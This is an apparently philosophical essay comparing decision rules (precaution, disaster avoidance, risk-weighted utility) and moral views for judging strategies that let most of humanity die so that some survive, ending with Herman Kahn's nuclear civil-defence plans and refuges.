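Gardiner argues that his principle matches people's intuitions about central cases of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and claims that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better, although nobody can rank the practices from weak to strong. A ship's crew might slow down in fog, post a lookout and carry lifeboats, but having lifeboats doesn't make it sensible to sail at full speed towards an iceberg.

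### Precaution and the refusal to gamble

The best-known rule for uncertain dangers is the precautionary principle. Under its strong form, people should take precautions against a serious harm, usually to the environment, whenever they can't rule it out. Under a weaker form, uncertainty is only no excuse for doing nothing. If the government extends the strong form to technology in general, it seems to exclude B. It also excludes A, and may even exclude C, because holding back leaves people exposed to other dangers, some of which the technology might have helped with.

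This is part of a common complaint. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) reports that critics find current versions of the principle too vague and ambiguous to guide decisions. Buchak adds that a rule with a threshold can require very different actions in nearly identical cases. A harm just short of "serious" requires no precautions, while a slightly larger one may require expensive ones.

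Hans Jonas, whose book *The Imperative of Responsibility* influenced the precautionary principle, offered a stricter and simpler rule, that people must never risk humanity's existence, whatever they hope to gain. *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works* (2004) quotes his demand that the effects of an action be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Jonas thought people notice the value of something only when they might lose it, and he wanted them to look for such dangers while they could still act.

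Jonas's rule excludes B because the government would be risking everyone's life for a benefit. It also excludes A unless the guarantee is sound. Even with a sound guarantee, if the 80 million survivors lived permanently under another's power, theirs might not be the "genuine" human life that Jonas wanted to protect.

Like Schell's refusal to gamble, Jonas's rule seems to forbid even holding back. His defenders can reply that holding back isn't a gamble, because the 0.1% risk of extinction comes from dangers the government didn't create. This reply works in the example as it stands. But suppose holding back carried a 5% chance of extinction, from an asteroid that only the new technology could deflect. Option B would then more than halve the risk, but a ban on gambling with humanity's existence would forbid it, even though it gave humanity the best chance of survival.

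### Minimising the probability of disaster

Gregory Kavka developed a different rule, the disaster avoidance principle, while writing about nuclear deterrence. Deterrence is the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, in this case with nuclear weapons. He thought a superpower had to choose between risking nuclear war and risking domination by its rival, which was more likely but less disastrous. He believed that neither maximin nor the usual method of weighing outcomes by their probabilities could plausibly handle this choice. He proposed minimising the probability that any disaster happens, and concluded that deterrence was permissible.

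The ranking under this principle depends on what counts as a disaster. If only extinction counts, the probabilities are 0.5% for A, 2% for B and 0.1% for C, so C is best, followed by A and then B. If the death of most people counts, A is certain to cause a disaster and is the worst option.

Kavka's example supports the broader definition, since he counted both war and domination as disasters. The choice between A and B also resembles the one in his example, because B carries a small risk of the worse disaster while A makes a lesser one certain. Under that definition, his principle would favour B, the gamble, over A, the plan to save some people.

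The principle has the advantage of requiring little information. A government may not know whether an option has a 2% or a 4% chance of ending in disaster, but still know that the option is riskier than holding back. However, the principle treats all disasters above a threshold of severity as equally bad. A government that followed it strictly would accept a 2% chance of extinction to avoid a 3% chance of a much milder disaster that also passed the threshold.

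McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, gives severity more weight and reaches the opposite conclusion about deterrence. He argues that nuclear war would be far worse than Soviet domination, especially if we count people in neutral countries and later generations. In his view, one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely. This holds only if the increase in probability is not significantly greater than the decrease and the policy's other bad effects do not outweigh the gain. He concludes that the United States would do better to give up nuclear weapons and rely on non-nuclear defence.

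This reasoning doesn't support a some-survivors strategy, because McMahan's conditions aren't met. Moving from B to A reduces the chance of the worst outcome by only 1.5 percentage points, from 2% to 0.5%, while the chance that most people die and some survive rises from zero to 99.5%. The increase is about 66 times as large as the decrease.

McMahan also says that people should accept a larger increase in the lesser evil if the greater evil is worse by comparison. If we multiply the badness of each outcome by its probability, A is better than B only when extinction is more than about 66 times as bad as the death of 99% of humanity. Some people think it is, because they count everyone who would never be born. Even they should prefer C, holding back, to A, because C has a lower chance of extinction and avoids the certain deaths.

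### Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

Expected utility is an expected value calculated from scores for how good each outcome is. Suppose that extinction scores 0 and a world where everyone lives without the technology scores 100. Holding back then has an expected utility of 99.9. If the technology would make life 2% better, B's good outcome scores 102, and its expected utility is 0.98 × 102, or about 99.96. A government that maximises expected utility would therefore choose B, accepting an extra 1.9% chance of killing everyone in return for a 2% improvement in people's lives.

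Many people would find that reckless. In *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, Ayres and Sandilya (1986) warn that formal utility maximisation can select policies that fail to prevent catastrophes even when prevention would be fairly cheap. A defender can keep the rule but change the value it gives to extinction, arguing that extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive.

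Buchak changes the rule itself. She thinks that people who agree on how good and how likely the outcomes are can still reasonably disagree about how much to let the worse ones influence them. Her risk-weighted expected utility includes this attitude as a separate factor. For an option with two possible outcomes, the formula is:

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r(p) is the weight a person gives it. If r(p) equals p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person uses a smaller weight, such as p².

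Buchak illustrates this with a choice between law school and music school. Law offers a 99% chance of a career worth 1, music offers a 10% chance of a career worth 10, and failure is worth 0 either way. Ordinary expected utility slightly favours music, by 1 to 0.99. If the probability p of success is weighted as p², law scores higher, by about 0.98 to 0.1. Law would score higher even if success in music were worth 90.

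She regards both choices as reasonable for someone deciding about her own life. But when people decide for others whose attitudes to risk they don't know, she argues that they should assume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. For example, a driver who finds that her car's seatbelts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to stop for repairs and arrive late.

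Buchak speculates that a reasonable person might care about the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much as the better half, but not much more. A weight of p^2.5 gives roughly this ratio. In her climate example, unrestricted industry carries a 5% chance of drastic warming, scored at −10,000 for future people, and a 95% chance of a benefit scored at 500. Restrictions cut the chance of drastic warming to 1% but reduce the benefit to zero. Ordinary expected utility favours industry (−25 against −100 for restrictions), while the cautious weight favours restrictions (about −248 against −764 for industry).

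The same weight can be applied to the number of people who survive each of the three options.

| Option | Expected survivors | Risk-weighted survivors |
|---|---|---|
| A: save some | 79.6 million | 79 million |
| B: gamble | 7.84 billion | 7.61 billion |
| C: hold back | 7.99 billion | 7.98 billion |

Caution therefore widens C's lead over B without making A attractive. If we count the technology's benefits, they would have to improve life by about 5%, instead of 2%, for B to beat C. Caution also makes the species' survival matter more in the choice between A and B, but A still wins only if extinction is more than about 27 times as bad as the death of 99% of humanity, down from 66 times.

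Buchak also explains why attitudes to risk matter so much in a case like this. Someone who can choose many times between a guaranteed four dollars and a coin toss that pays ten dollars or nothing should usually take the tosses, because the results will average close to five dollars. Humanity can't rely on averaging in this way, because it can go extinct only once.

Buchak's approach has difficulties. The cautious default is meant for people whose attitudes are unknown, but most of those at risk under A, B and C are alive and could be asked, and they would disagree with one another. Buchak considers a rule that forbids any risk to which someone in the group would object, but doesn't endorse it, because it may ignore the less cautious members altogether. She also admits she can't explain why people may complain about a risk that someone took for them but not about an opportunity that someone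 passed up.

A more surprising objection is that cautious rules can favor extinction. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that rules which give extra weight to worse outcomes sometimes recommend hastening human extinction. They can do so when some possible futures, such as one of endless suffering, are worse than extinction. Maximin has the same problem, and might reject A if the survivors could face such a future. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that even very cautious people might do better to reduce the dangers humanity will face than to avoid them by ending humanity.

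All these calculations also assume that the government knows the probabilities. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) distinguishes caution about bad outcomes from ambiguity aversion, which means acting as if uncertain probabilities were unfavourable. She considers caution the better basis for the precautionary principle. Ambiguity aversion could still matter for a some-survivors strategy, because nobody has tested its guarantee that some people survive. If the chance that A causes extinction might be anywhere from zero to 3%, an ambiguity-averse government would treat it as 3%, and A would lose its only advantage over B.

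### Too risky compared with what?

A's 0.5% chance of extinction is five times the risk of holding back and a quarter of the risk of the gamble. Calling A "too risky" is therefore unclear without saying what the alternatives are. The table shows what each rule selects when the government can hold back and when it can't.

| Rule | If holding back is possible | If only A and B are possible |
|---|---|---|
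| Maximin, believing the guarantee | A | A |
| Maximin, doubting the guarantee | Three-way tie | Tie |
| Lowest chance of extinction | C | A |
| Lowest chance that most people die | C | B |
| Fewest expected deaths | C | B |
| Most risk-weighted survivors | C | B |

The sceptics' claim is strongest when holding back is possible. Option C then has both a lower chance of extinction than A and far fewer expected deaths, so the government doesn't need to decide how much worse extinction is than mass death. It would choose A only if it used maximin and believed the guarantee. When holding back is impossible, the claim is weaker because A does reduce the chance of extinction. The better objection to A is then the 7.92 billion deaths.

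Supporters of dangerous projects often say that holding back isn't possible because a rival will go ahead anyway. Suppose that a rival might choose B if the government holds back, and that A would somehow prevent this. If the chance of the rival choosing B exceeds about 21%, holding back carries a higher risk of extinction than A. Holding back still has far fewer expected deaths, at most 160 million even if the rival is certain to act. The government would also need evidence about the rival, since the supporters' claim is a forecast and may be wrong.

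A comparison can also leave out a better option. McMahan claims only that giving up nuclear weapons is better than deterrence as the United States then practised it. A third policy, such as keeping the smallest arsenal that would deter a nuclear attack, might be better than both. Similarly, a government can both hold back and prepare survivors. If it held back and built a shelter with a 95% chance of preserving the species in a catastrophe, the risk of extinction would fall from 0.1% to 0.005%, and the plan wouldn't require anyone to die.

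## Weighing partial survival

Suppose a government can't hold back and must choose between two options. Option A lets 99% of people die and is meant to keep the rest alive. Option B carries a 2% chance of killing everyone. If the government goes by expected value, it should choose A only if extinction is more than about 66 times as bad as the death of 99% of humanity. Philosophers have argued about this ratio for forty years, often starting from an example by Derek Parfit.

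In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The order from best to worst is easy to agree on, and Parfit asks which step down is larger. He expected most people to choose the step from peace to the war that kills 99%, which accounts for almost all the deaths, but he thought the step from 99% to 100% was "very much greater".

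His reason is how much time humanity may have left. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted one day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. Killing everyone would end that history, whereas the 1% who survive the smaller war might continue it.

Parfit names two groups who would agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total happiness in them, would regret the loss of the happiness that later people would have had. Other people care little about the total but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries. The two groups would want different things from the survivors. A large population of contented farmers might satisfy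 the utilitarians but would disappoint people who hoped for scientific progress.

### How people judge the three outcomes

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's claim about how most people judge extinction. They replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference between the first and second or between the second and third was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

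The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to this plain version or to one of four variants, then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | What participants read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | It kills 80% or 100% of zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
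| Sterility | Nobody dies, but 80% or 100% of people can no longer have children | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder | The plain version, with a request to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | Unless everyone dies, humanity has a very long and much happier future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least in the plain version. Schubert and colleagues think participants focus on the immediate victims and neglect what comes later. More people found extinction uniquely bad in the zebra and sterility versions, which make the immediate harm less vivid, although the effect of sterility in the American sample was too small to rule out chance. Oxford students answered similarly to the public, with 37% finding extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 77% in the utopian one. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the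 shares were 86% and 95%.

These percentages exclude everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including 17% of the British participants in the plain version and a third of the Oxford students. The experiment also used 80% where Parfit used 99%. With eight billion people alive, going from 80% to 100% adds 1.6 billion deaths, while going from 99% to 100% adds only 80 million. People who focus on deaths might therefore find extinction even less distinctive in Parfit's version. The experiment also didn't ask anyone to choose between gambles, and a real government couldn't promise the recovery assumed in the utopian version.

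Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad, and Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful reflection might lead more people to this view. But half of the British participants and about 60% of the Americans still disagreed after a reminder about the long term. Some of them may have thought about future people and decided that nobody is harmed by not being born.

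*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that about two-thirds of American and 70% of Chinese participants said human extinction within the next century would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die.

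Few people seem to combine these reasons by multiplying the size of a loss by its probability. In one experiment, some American participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered the median probability of extinction at which they thought preventing it should become society's top priority from 20% to 9.5%. Neither this exercise nor a short course in expected value changed how participants ranked extinction against healthcare, education and other concerns.

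### Survivors as ancestors

Longtermists, who believe that the best choice often depends mainly on its effects in the distant future, value survivors because a recovered society could last for millions of years. Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that humanity's future could contain 10^16 lives or more. With today's population and 80-year lifespans, about 100 million people would be born each year, so reaching that number would take 100 million years. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique of research on existential risk, reports estimates as high as 10^58 if computers can simulate happy beings. On this view, the 80 million survivors of option A matter mainly because of the descendants they could have.

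The argument assumes that it is good for additional happy people to exist. In a survey by Schubert and colleagues, Americans were close to neutral on whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also expected the future to be only about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future thought extinction would be worse.

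There are other ways to value future lives besides adding up their happiness. In *Discussion Thread*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant points out that additional happy lives might each add value, but less as their number grows. Or new people might improve the world only if their lives are better than the average so far. Preventing extinction might also matter because people alive today want descendants, though the participant accepts that this wouldn't make it astronomically valuable.

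### When harm needs a victim

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so people who are never born don't count. Extinction then means eight billion deaths, and partial survival under option A means 7.92 billion, so extinction is only about 1% worse. Option B is much better than A because it has 160 million expected deaths, about one-fiftieth as many. The survival of the species hardly affects the comparison.

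Extinction may not be bad at all if nobody has to die early. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that prevents them from having children. Human history ends, but nobody is worse off. A participant in *Discussion Thread* similarly wouldn't consider it a great moral catastrophe if humanity died out because of falling birth rates.

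Parfit thought this view was deeply mistaken, though not obviously so. He imagines that Clare can either have a child now who will die at forty, or wait two months and have a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, her child has no complaint, because that child would otherwise never have existed. The same is true of a cheap energy policy that causes deadly floods centuries later. The policy would change who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who drown would not have existed under a cleaner policy.

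Option A has this problem too. Everyone born after the catastrophe would owe their existence to it, since different people would have been born under B. A isn't worse for them, even if their lives are short and hard, as long as those lives are worth living. Someone who counts only harms to particular people can therefore object to the 7.92 billion deaths, but not to the poverty of the survivors' grandchildren. Parfit notes that many people take a middle position, in which such effects count against a choice, but less than if they made somebody worse off. This position would also give the loss of people who are never born less weight, but more than zero.

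Contractualists reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They regard an act as wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end civilisation and rational life, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. On her view, extinction itself would wrong nobody, but most ways of causing it would wrong someone.

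Under this approach, partial survival could in one respect be worse than immediate extinction, because it leaves 80 million people who have lost almost everyone they knew. Most survivors would presumably still prefer to be alive. But promising that some people will survive does very little to answer the complaints of those who would die.

### Humanity as something worth keeping

Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, many of them horribly and too soon. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that the main difference seems to be whether others survive them, and asks why this should matter.

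One answer is that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts this with the idea that people should maximize the number of happy lives. He develops the view that humanity has "final" value, meaning value in itself and not as a means to something else, and that the right response to such value is to help humanity continue. Similarly, people who love a language want their grandchildren to speak it, but don't necessarily want as many speakers as possible.

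The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people do today depends on the expectation that others will live after them. For example, a scientist might see little point in a slow search for a cure if nobody would be left to benefit.

These views give a stronger reason to value the survival of a small group than the longtermist argument does. Eighty million people are more than enough for humanity to continue, and their survival would be worthwhile even if they never settled the galaxy. Even a group that never rebuilt its cities would preserve something of value.

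But it isn't clear how much of humanity the group would preserve. According to *'Humanity'*, a paper that discusses Frick's argument, most people seem to think of humanity as something more like an institution that exists independently of its members than as simply all the humans who are alive. An institution can collapse while its members live. If the survivors lost every library and most of the world's languages, someone who valued humanity for its culture might think that very little of it had survived. The paper notes that Frick asks what humanity's survival consists in but doesn't settle the question.

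The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons, which don't depend on anyone's attachments, but he expects these eventually to favour ending the species sooner. His argument concerns the far future, so it doesn't imply that a government should accept extinction now, but it does challenge the idea that keeping the species going is always worth any sacrifice.

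### How many future lives would justify option A?

A single number, V, can express the disagreement between these views. V is the value, measured in present lives, of all the future lives that extinction would prevent. It equals the number of future people if a future life matters as much as a present one, and it is zero on a person-affecting view.

Suppose first that survivors who avoid extinction always recover. In billions of lives, the expected losses are:

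Loss under A = 7.92 + 0.005 × (0.08 + V) = 7.9204 + 0.005V

Loss under B = 0.02 × (8 + V) = 0.16 + 0.02V

A has the smaller loss when 0.015V is greater than 7.7604 billion, so V must exceed about 517 billion. This threshold is the earlier ratio of 66 to 1, converted into lives.

That is about 65 times the present population, or the number of people who would be born in 5,200 years at today's rate. Bostrom's conservative estimate is about 19,000 times larger. Even someone who values a future life at one ten-thousandth of a present one would get a V of one trillion from his estimate, and would therefore prefer A.

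However, the survivors might not recover. Let r be the probability that they do, given that they avoid extinction, and suppose for now that the whole value of the future is lost if they don't. A then preserves the future with probability 0.995r, and B with probability 0.98. A is better only if:

(0.995r − 0.98) × V > 7.7604

The left side is positive only when r exceeds 0.98 ÷ 0.995, or about 98.5%. Below that, A is more likely than B to lose the future, so increasing V makes A look even worse.

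| Chance that the survivors recover | V needed for A to beat B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 517 billion |
| 99% | 1.5 trillion |
| 98.5% | 103 trillion |
| 98% | No value is large enough |

This is a serious problem for anyone who supports A for the sake of the future. Most of the evidence on survivors' prospects concerns whether they would last, and rebuilding a large, technically capable society is harder than lasting. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 98% chance of recovery from a 99% chance.

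Some-survivors strategies are also easier to defend when the alternative carries a high risk of extinction. If B had a 20% chance of causing extinction instead of 2%, A would be better once V exceeded about 32 billion, assuming certain recovery. The required chance of recovery would fall to just over 80%. Option C, holding back, is still better than A for any V of zero or more.

The algebra omits any benefits the technology would bring under B, and including them would raise the threshold for A. It also assigns no value to the future if survivors never recover. If their descendants' lives were still worth half of V in total, the required chance of recovery would fall from 98.5% to about 97%.

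Someone who values humanity's continued existence for its own sake could drop the recovery condition entirely. A would then be better than B if that existence were worth more than 517 billion lives. But it is hard to see how anyone could arrive at such a figure, since part of the view's appeal is that it doesn't depend on counting future people.

The algebra also gives no extra weight to the worst outcomes. The cautious weighting from Buchak's approach lowers the threshold for V to roughly 200 billion if recovery is certain. The 98.5% requirement stays the same, because caution doesn't change which option is more likely to preserve the future. The largest omission is moral, because the formula treats killing a living person as the same kind of loss as preventing a future life. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to sacrifice people for future generations will reject A however large V is.

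### What kind of life?

V can also be negative. A participant in *Discussion Thread* who believes that only suffering matters doesn't think extinction itself is bad, but thinks a future full of suffering would be very bad. Others there doubt that the future would be good on balance, partly because of how people treat animals. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes such "pro-extinctionist" views from "equivalence" views, on which extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, and "further-loss" views, which also count what is lost afterwards.

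A negative V can favor A for a strange reason. If the survivors could not recover, and the future were worth less than about minus 7.9 billion lives, A would beat B by preventing that future. Few people would accept this as a reason to let 7.92 billion people die. In *Discussion Thread*, one participant who expects a bad future still says it would be hard to increase extinction risk without breaking sound rules against lying and killing.

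People hopeful about the future may still disagree about what counts as recovery. On Bostrom's broad definition, a permanent failure to develop advanced technology is an existential catastrophe, even if people live well. Cremer and Kemp object that many people would not group extinction with a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years. Someone who values freedom, virtue or equality may not find a future without industry abhorrent.

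The standard for success changes the calculation for A. If a peaceful farming society counts as a full success, far fewer conditions must hold, and r could be much higher. If only a technological society counts, the survivors must also recover metalworking, medicine and schools, and last long enough to use them. Survivors meet neither standard if they live under a dictator or a machine that can end their good fortune at any time, even if they are healthy and numerous.

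### Who survives, and who agreed to it?

Places can be allocated in different ways without changing the total number of survivors. Suppose the government fills all 80 million places by lottery. Before the draw, each person has about a 1% chance of surviving under A, compared with 98% under B and 99.9% under C. Anyone who cares mainly about staying alive would refuse A.

If the government has already chosen the survivors, the chosen have a 99.5% chance of surviving under A, compared with 98% under B. Everyone else's chance falls from 98% under B to zero under A. Many of the chosen might also refuse, since they would lose nearly everybody they love. The plan could win general consent only if people cared enough about humanity's future to give up their own lives for it. Some would, but a government can't assume that billions are willing.

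Option B also has this problem, because it exposes everyone to a 2% chance of death whether they agree or not. But the risk is the same for everyone, including the people who make the decision. A leader with a guaranteed place under Option A has much less reason to look for a safer plan.

A lottery is fairer than selling places or reserving them for the people who built the technology, but it may not produce a community that can survive. With 80 million places, a random draw would include about 1% of the world's farmers, nurses and electricians, probably enough of each. With three thousand places on Mars, it might leave the settlement without anyone who could repair an air pump. The smaller the group, the more its organisers will want to choose people for their skills, health or ability to have children, and the harder it will be to justify the choice to those left behind. They could reserve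 some places for people with essential skills and fill them by lottery from everyone qualified, which would at least prevent them from simply choosing their friends.

### Should one moral theory decide?

Cremer and Kemp argue that choices like these should not rest on a single moral theory. They mainly criticise the "techno-utopian approach", which combines longtermism, the utilitarian aim of maximising total well-being, and the hope that technology will turn humans into something better. They accept that an unpopular theory can be true, but think it dangerous to rely on one when its conclusions affect everyone. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

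If the future contains 10^16 lives and each counts fully, it is worth sacrificing a billion people to raise the chance of preserving that future by one in ten million. Cremer and Kemp think a diverse group of citizens would be extremely unlikely to consider such a trade. Option A would mean almost eight times as many deaths, in return for an increase of at most 1.5 percentage points.

An evaluator who isn't sure which theory is right might average them. Suppose she is 99% confident in a person-affecting view, on which V is zero, and 1% confident that V is 10^16. The average is 10^14, almost 200 times the threshold of 517 billion, so she would choose A if recovery were certain, even though she is nearly sure that A is terrible. The theory with the largest numbers determines the result. Cremer and Kemp observe that this tends to happen with existing averaging methods once large future populations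 are assumed.

Cremer and Kemp would rather give the decision to the people who bear the risk, through citizens' assemblies that deliberate before they vote. They argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes, and that voters are unlikely to tolerate a disaster that would kill many of them. This would protect strongly against A, but less well against a plan that killed a small minority, since the majority might approve it. Future people have no vote, even though they could lose the most from a reckless gamble. Public opinion also depends on how the question is framed. In experiments by Schubert and colleagues, describing the future differently raised the share of Americans who found extinction uniquely bad from 19% to 67%. This sensitivity to framing is one reason Cremer and Kemp want people to deliberate as well as vote.

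They also want researchers to keep estimates of extinction risk separate from judgements about how bad extinction would be. For a some-survivors strategy, researchers would report the expected deaths, the chance of extinction and the chance of recovery as three separate figures. A citizen who thinks V is zero and one who thinks it is 10^16 could then use the same assessment and see where they disagree.

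### Which views support the sceptics?

The sceptics' argument about fragile conditions is most useful to longtermists, who need the survivors to recover as well as live. Every additional condition makes that less likely. But longtermists are also the most likely to oppose the sceptics' conclusion. If the alternative is a large risk of extinction and the survivors have good prospects, a longtermist may accept billions of deaths to preserve humanity's chance of a long future.

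People who value humanity's continuation for its own sake also have reason to worry about survivors living in fragile conditions, though they may require only that the survivors last. If they gave that continuation enough weight, they could support A even with no prospect of recovery.

People with person-affecting or contractualist views reject A for a different reason from the sceptics. They object that 7.92 billion people would die, which would be terrible even if the survivors were certain to be safe. They also have little reason to set a far stricter limit on extinction than on a disaster that kills nearly everyone. If a strategy guaranteed only that some people would survive, but in practice was very unlikely to kill anybody, they might have no serious objection to it.

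Objections about fairness and consent also do not depend on the survivors' prospects. Better seed stores and more reliable pumps would not make it right to let people die under a plan they had never agreed to.

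## Judging shelters, refuges and settlements off Earth

Several proposals aim at leaving survivors. The best known came from Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn paired numbers of deaths with the years the economy would need to recover, and asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. He thought they would not, at least if the war came soon and the country had prepared for it. President Kennedy later took the opposite view in a speech excerpted in Atomic Archive's *Effects of Nuclear War*, repeating the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's warning that the survivors would envy the dead.

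### Kahn's case for preparing

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959) contains the reasons he gave Congress. He argued that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but a limited one, and that preparation could limit it further. He told the committee that somebody has to calculate whether a country can get through a war, because no law of nature guarantees that it can. He didn't rely on humanity's record of surviving past disasters.

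Kahn's team divided the United States into an "A country", made up of the 50 to 100 largest cities, and a "B country", which was everything else and had well over 100 million people. They calculated that even if an attack completely destroyed the A country, the B country could probably survive and rebuild it in about ten years. Kahn admitted that he had "no faith in that calculation", though it was the best his team could do. He also cited the Soviet Union, which lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt in six years, a precedent that *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) includes among highlights from his work. However, about 60% of the Soviet population lived outside the area that Germany occupied, and nobody had to farm radioactive land.

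Kahn also had a plan for food grown on radioactive land. Fallout contains strontium-90, which collects in bones, so he suggested grading food by how much strontium-90 it contained. The cleanest food would go to children and pregnant women. A second grade, ten times as contaminated, would be expensive, and a third, ten times as contaminated as the second, would be cheap. Only people over 40 or 50 would eat the fourth grade, since they would probably die of something else before they developed bone cancer.

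Kahn guessed that the second grade would cost 5 or 10 cents a quart more than the third. A senior official at the Atomic Energy Commission thought the difference would be at least $50. Kahn conceded that if people refused to eat contaminated food, the country would not recover quickly. His plan therefore depended on trust as well as farming, so he wanted the government to print its post-war safety standards in peacetime, before anyone could suspect it of inventing them to suit the emergency.

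Kahn proposed spending $500 million, mostly on measures that would help immediately, such as radiation meters and supplies for buildings that could serve as fallout shelters. He thought inexpensive measures might save 20 to 50 million lives. If war came and the whole budget had achieved only that, each life saved would have cost $10 to $25. With reasonable preparation, the economy might regain half its pre-war level within a year and all of it in 5 to 15 years. Kahn's plan is more ambitious than a some-survivors strategy, since he expected well over half of Americans to live.

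The study was weakest on how different kinds of damage would combine. Kahn's team considered separately what would happen if fallout covered the country, if the large cities disappeared, and if a third of the people died, with everything else intact in each case, and concluded that the country could cope with each. Kahn told the committee that his team had "never even looked at" what would happen if all three occurred together, although he was moderately confident that the interactions wouldn't be crucial in an attack of the size the committee was studying.

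In *Agonising Misappraisal*, a review of the book, the physicist Rudolf Peierls (1961) was staggered to find a similar admission. He also objected to Kahn's assumption that production would fall only in proportion to the resources lost. If half the factories survive but the only ones that make ball bearings don't, production may fall by much more than half.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, later supported Peierls on this point. Its report *The Effects of Nuclear War* concluded that the effects nobody can calculate in advance are at least as important as those analysts try to quantify. The text at Atomic Archive gives an example from Hiroshima, where the blast destroyed the fire stations and left fires burning out of control. It adds that there is no reliable way to estimate how likely such combinations of effects are. But the report's chapter on a large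 Soviet attack, also at Atomic Archive, says that even a few million survivors could sustain a fairly modern economy under favourable circumstances.

### Does preparing for war make it easier to accept?

Many critics thought the exercise was wicked. The mathematician James Newman called Kahn's book "a moral tract on mass murder", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue*. In *Closed System*, a review of Kahn's next book, Shuttleworth sarcastically agreed that civil defence could reduce casualties, since a nuclear war on Earth would kill very few people if everyone first moved to the moon.

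In a 1961 letter titled *On Thermonuclear War*, like his book, Kahn replied to a milder critic that a treatise on cancer surgery doesn't make its readers indifferent to pain and death. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear war, but a weaker defence of preparing for it. A surgeon's skill doesn't make cancer more common, whereas a country that expects to survive a war may be more willing to risk one.

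Kahn told Congress that civil defence would make a strong foreign policy more "rational" because it would reduce the immediate risks, and he regarded this as an advantage. In a crisis, the United States could evacuate its cities to show that it was serious. If the Soviet Union still didn't back down, the United States might decide that war was less risky than giving way. Kahn also acknowledged that an aggressor with good shelters could consider accepting heavier retaliation, and that civil defence conflicted with some of the aims of disarmament.

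However, Levin notes in *Nuclear Philosopher* that Kahn opposed small battlefield nuclear weapons because he feared they would erase the line between nuclear and ordinary war. He thought shelters would make American threats believable, which would deter aggression and make war less likely.

Peierls thought Kahn underestimated how much uncertainty already restrained both sides. Each avoided provoking the other too far because a crisis might lead to a major war even if starting one would be crazy. Peierls also reasoned that if war would annihilate everyone, nobody would gain by striking first to prevent an attack. Anything that makes a war look survivable weakens that restraint, although Peierls doesn't make this argument against shelters.

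Suppose a war would kill 100 million people without shelters and 50 million with them. Shelters would then reduce the expected number of deaths unless they at least doubled the chance of war. Kahn would say they reduce that chance, and his critics would say they increase it. Neither side could test its claim, and later history doesn't show who was right, because nobody knows how the same crises would have gone in a country with more shelters.

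### Refuges on Earth

Kahn wanted to protect most of a country. A refuge protects far fewer people but can protect them more thoroughly. Nick D and Rob S (2019) disagreed when they began their joint essay on refuges, with one favouring sealed communities on Earth and the other colonies in space. They compared the two as refuges for 4,000 families, or 16,000 people.

| | Sealed refuge on Earth | Settlement off Earth |
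|---|---|---|
| Dangers it suits best | Pandemics, nuclear or volcanic winter, severe climate change | The same dangers, and asteroid or nuclear strikes on Earth |
| Supplies | Its own food, water, energy and air | The same, with nothing to salvage outside |
| Estimated cost | $250,000 per family, or $1 billion | $1.6 billion to $160 billion for transport to Mars alone |
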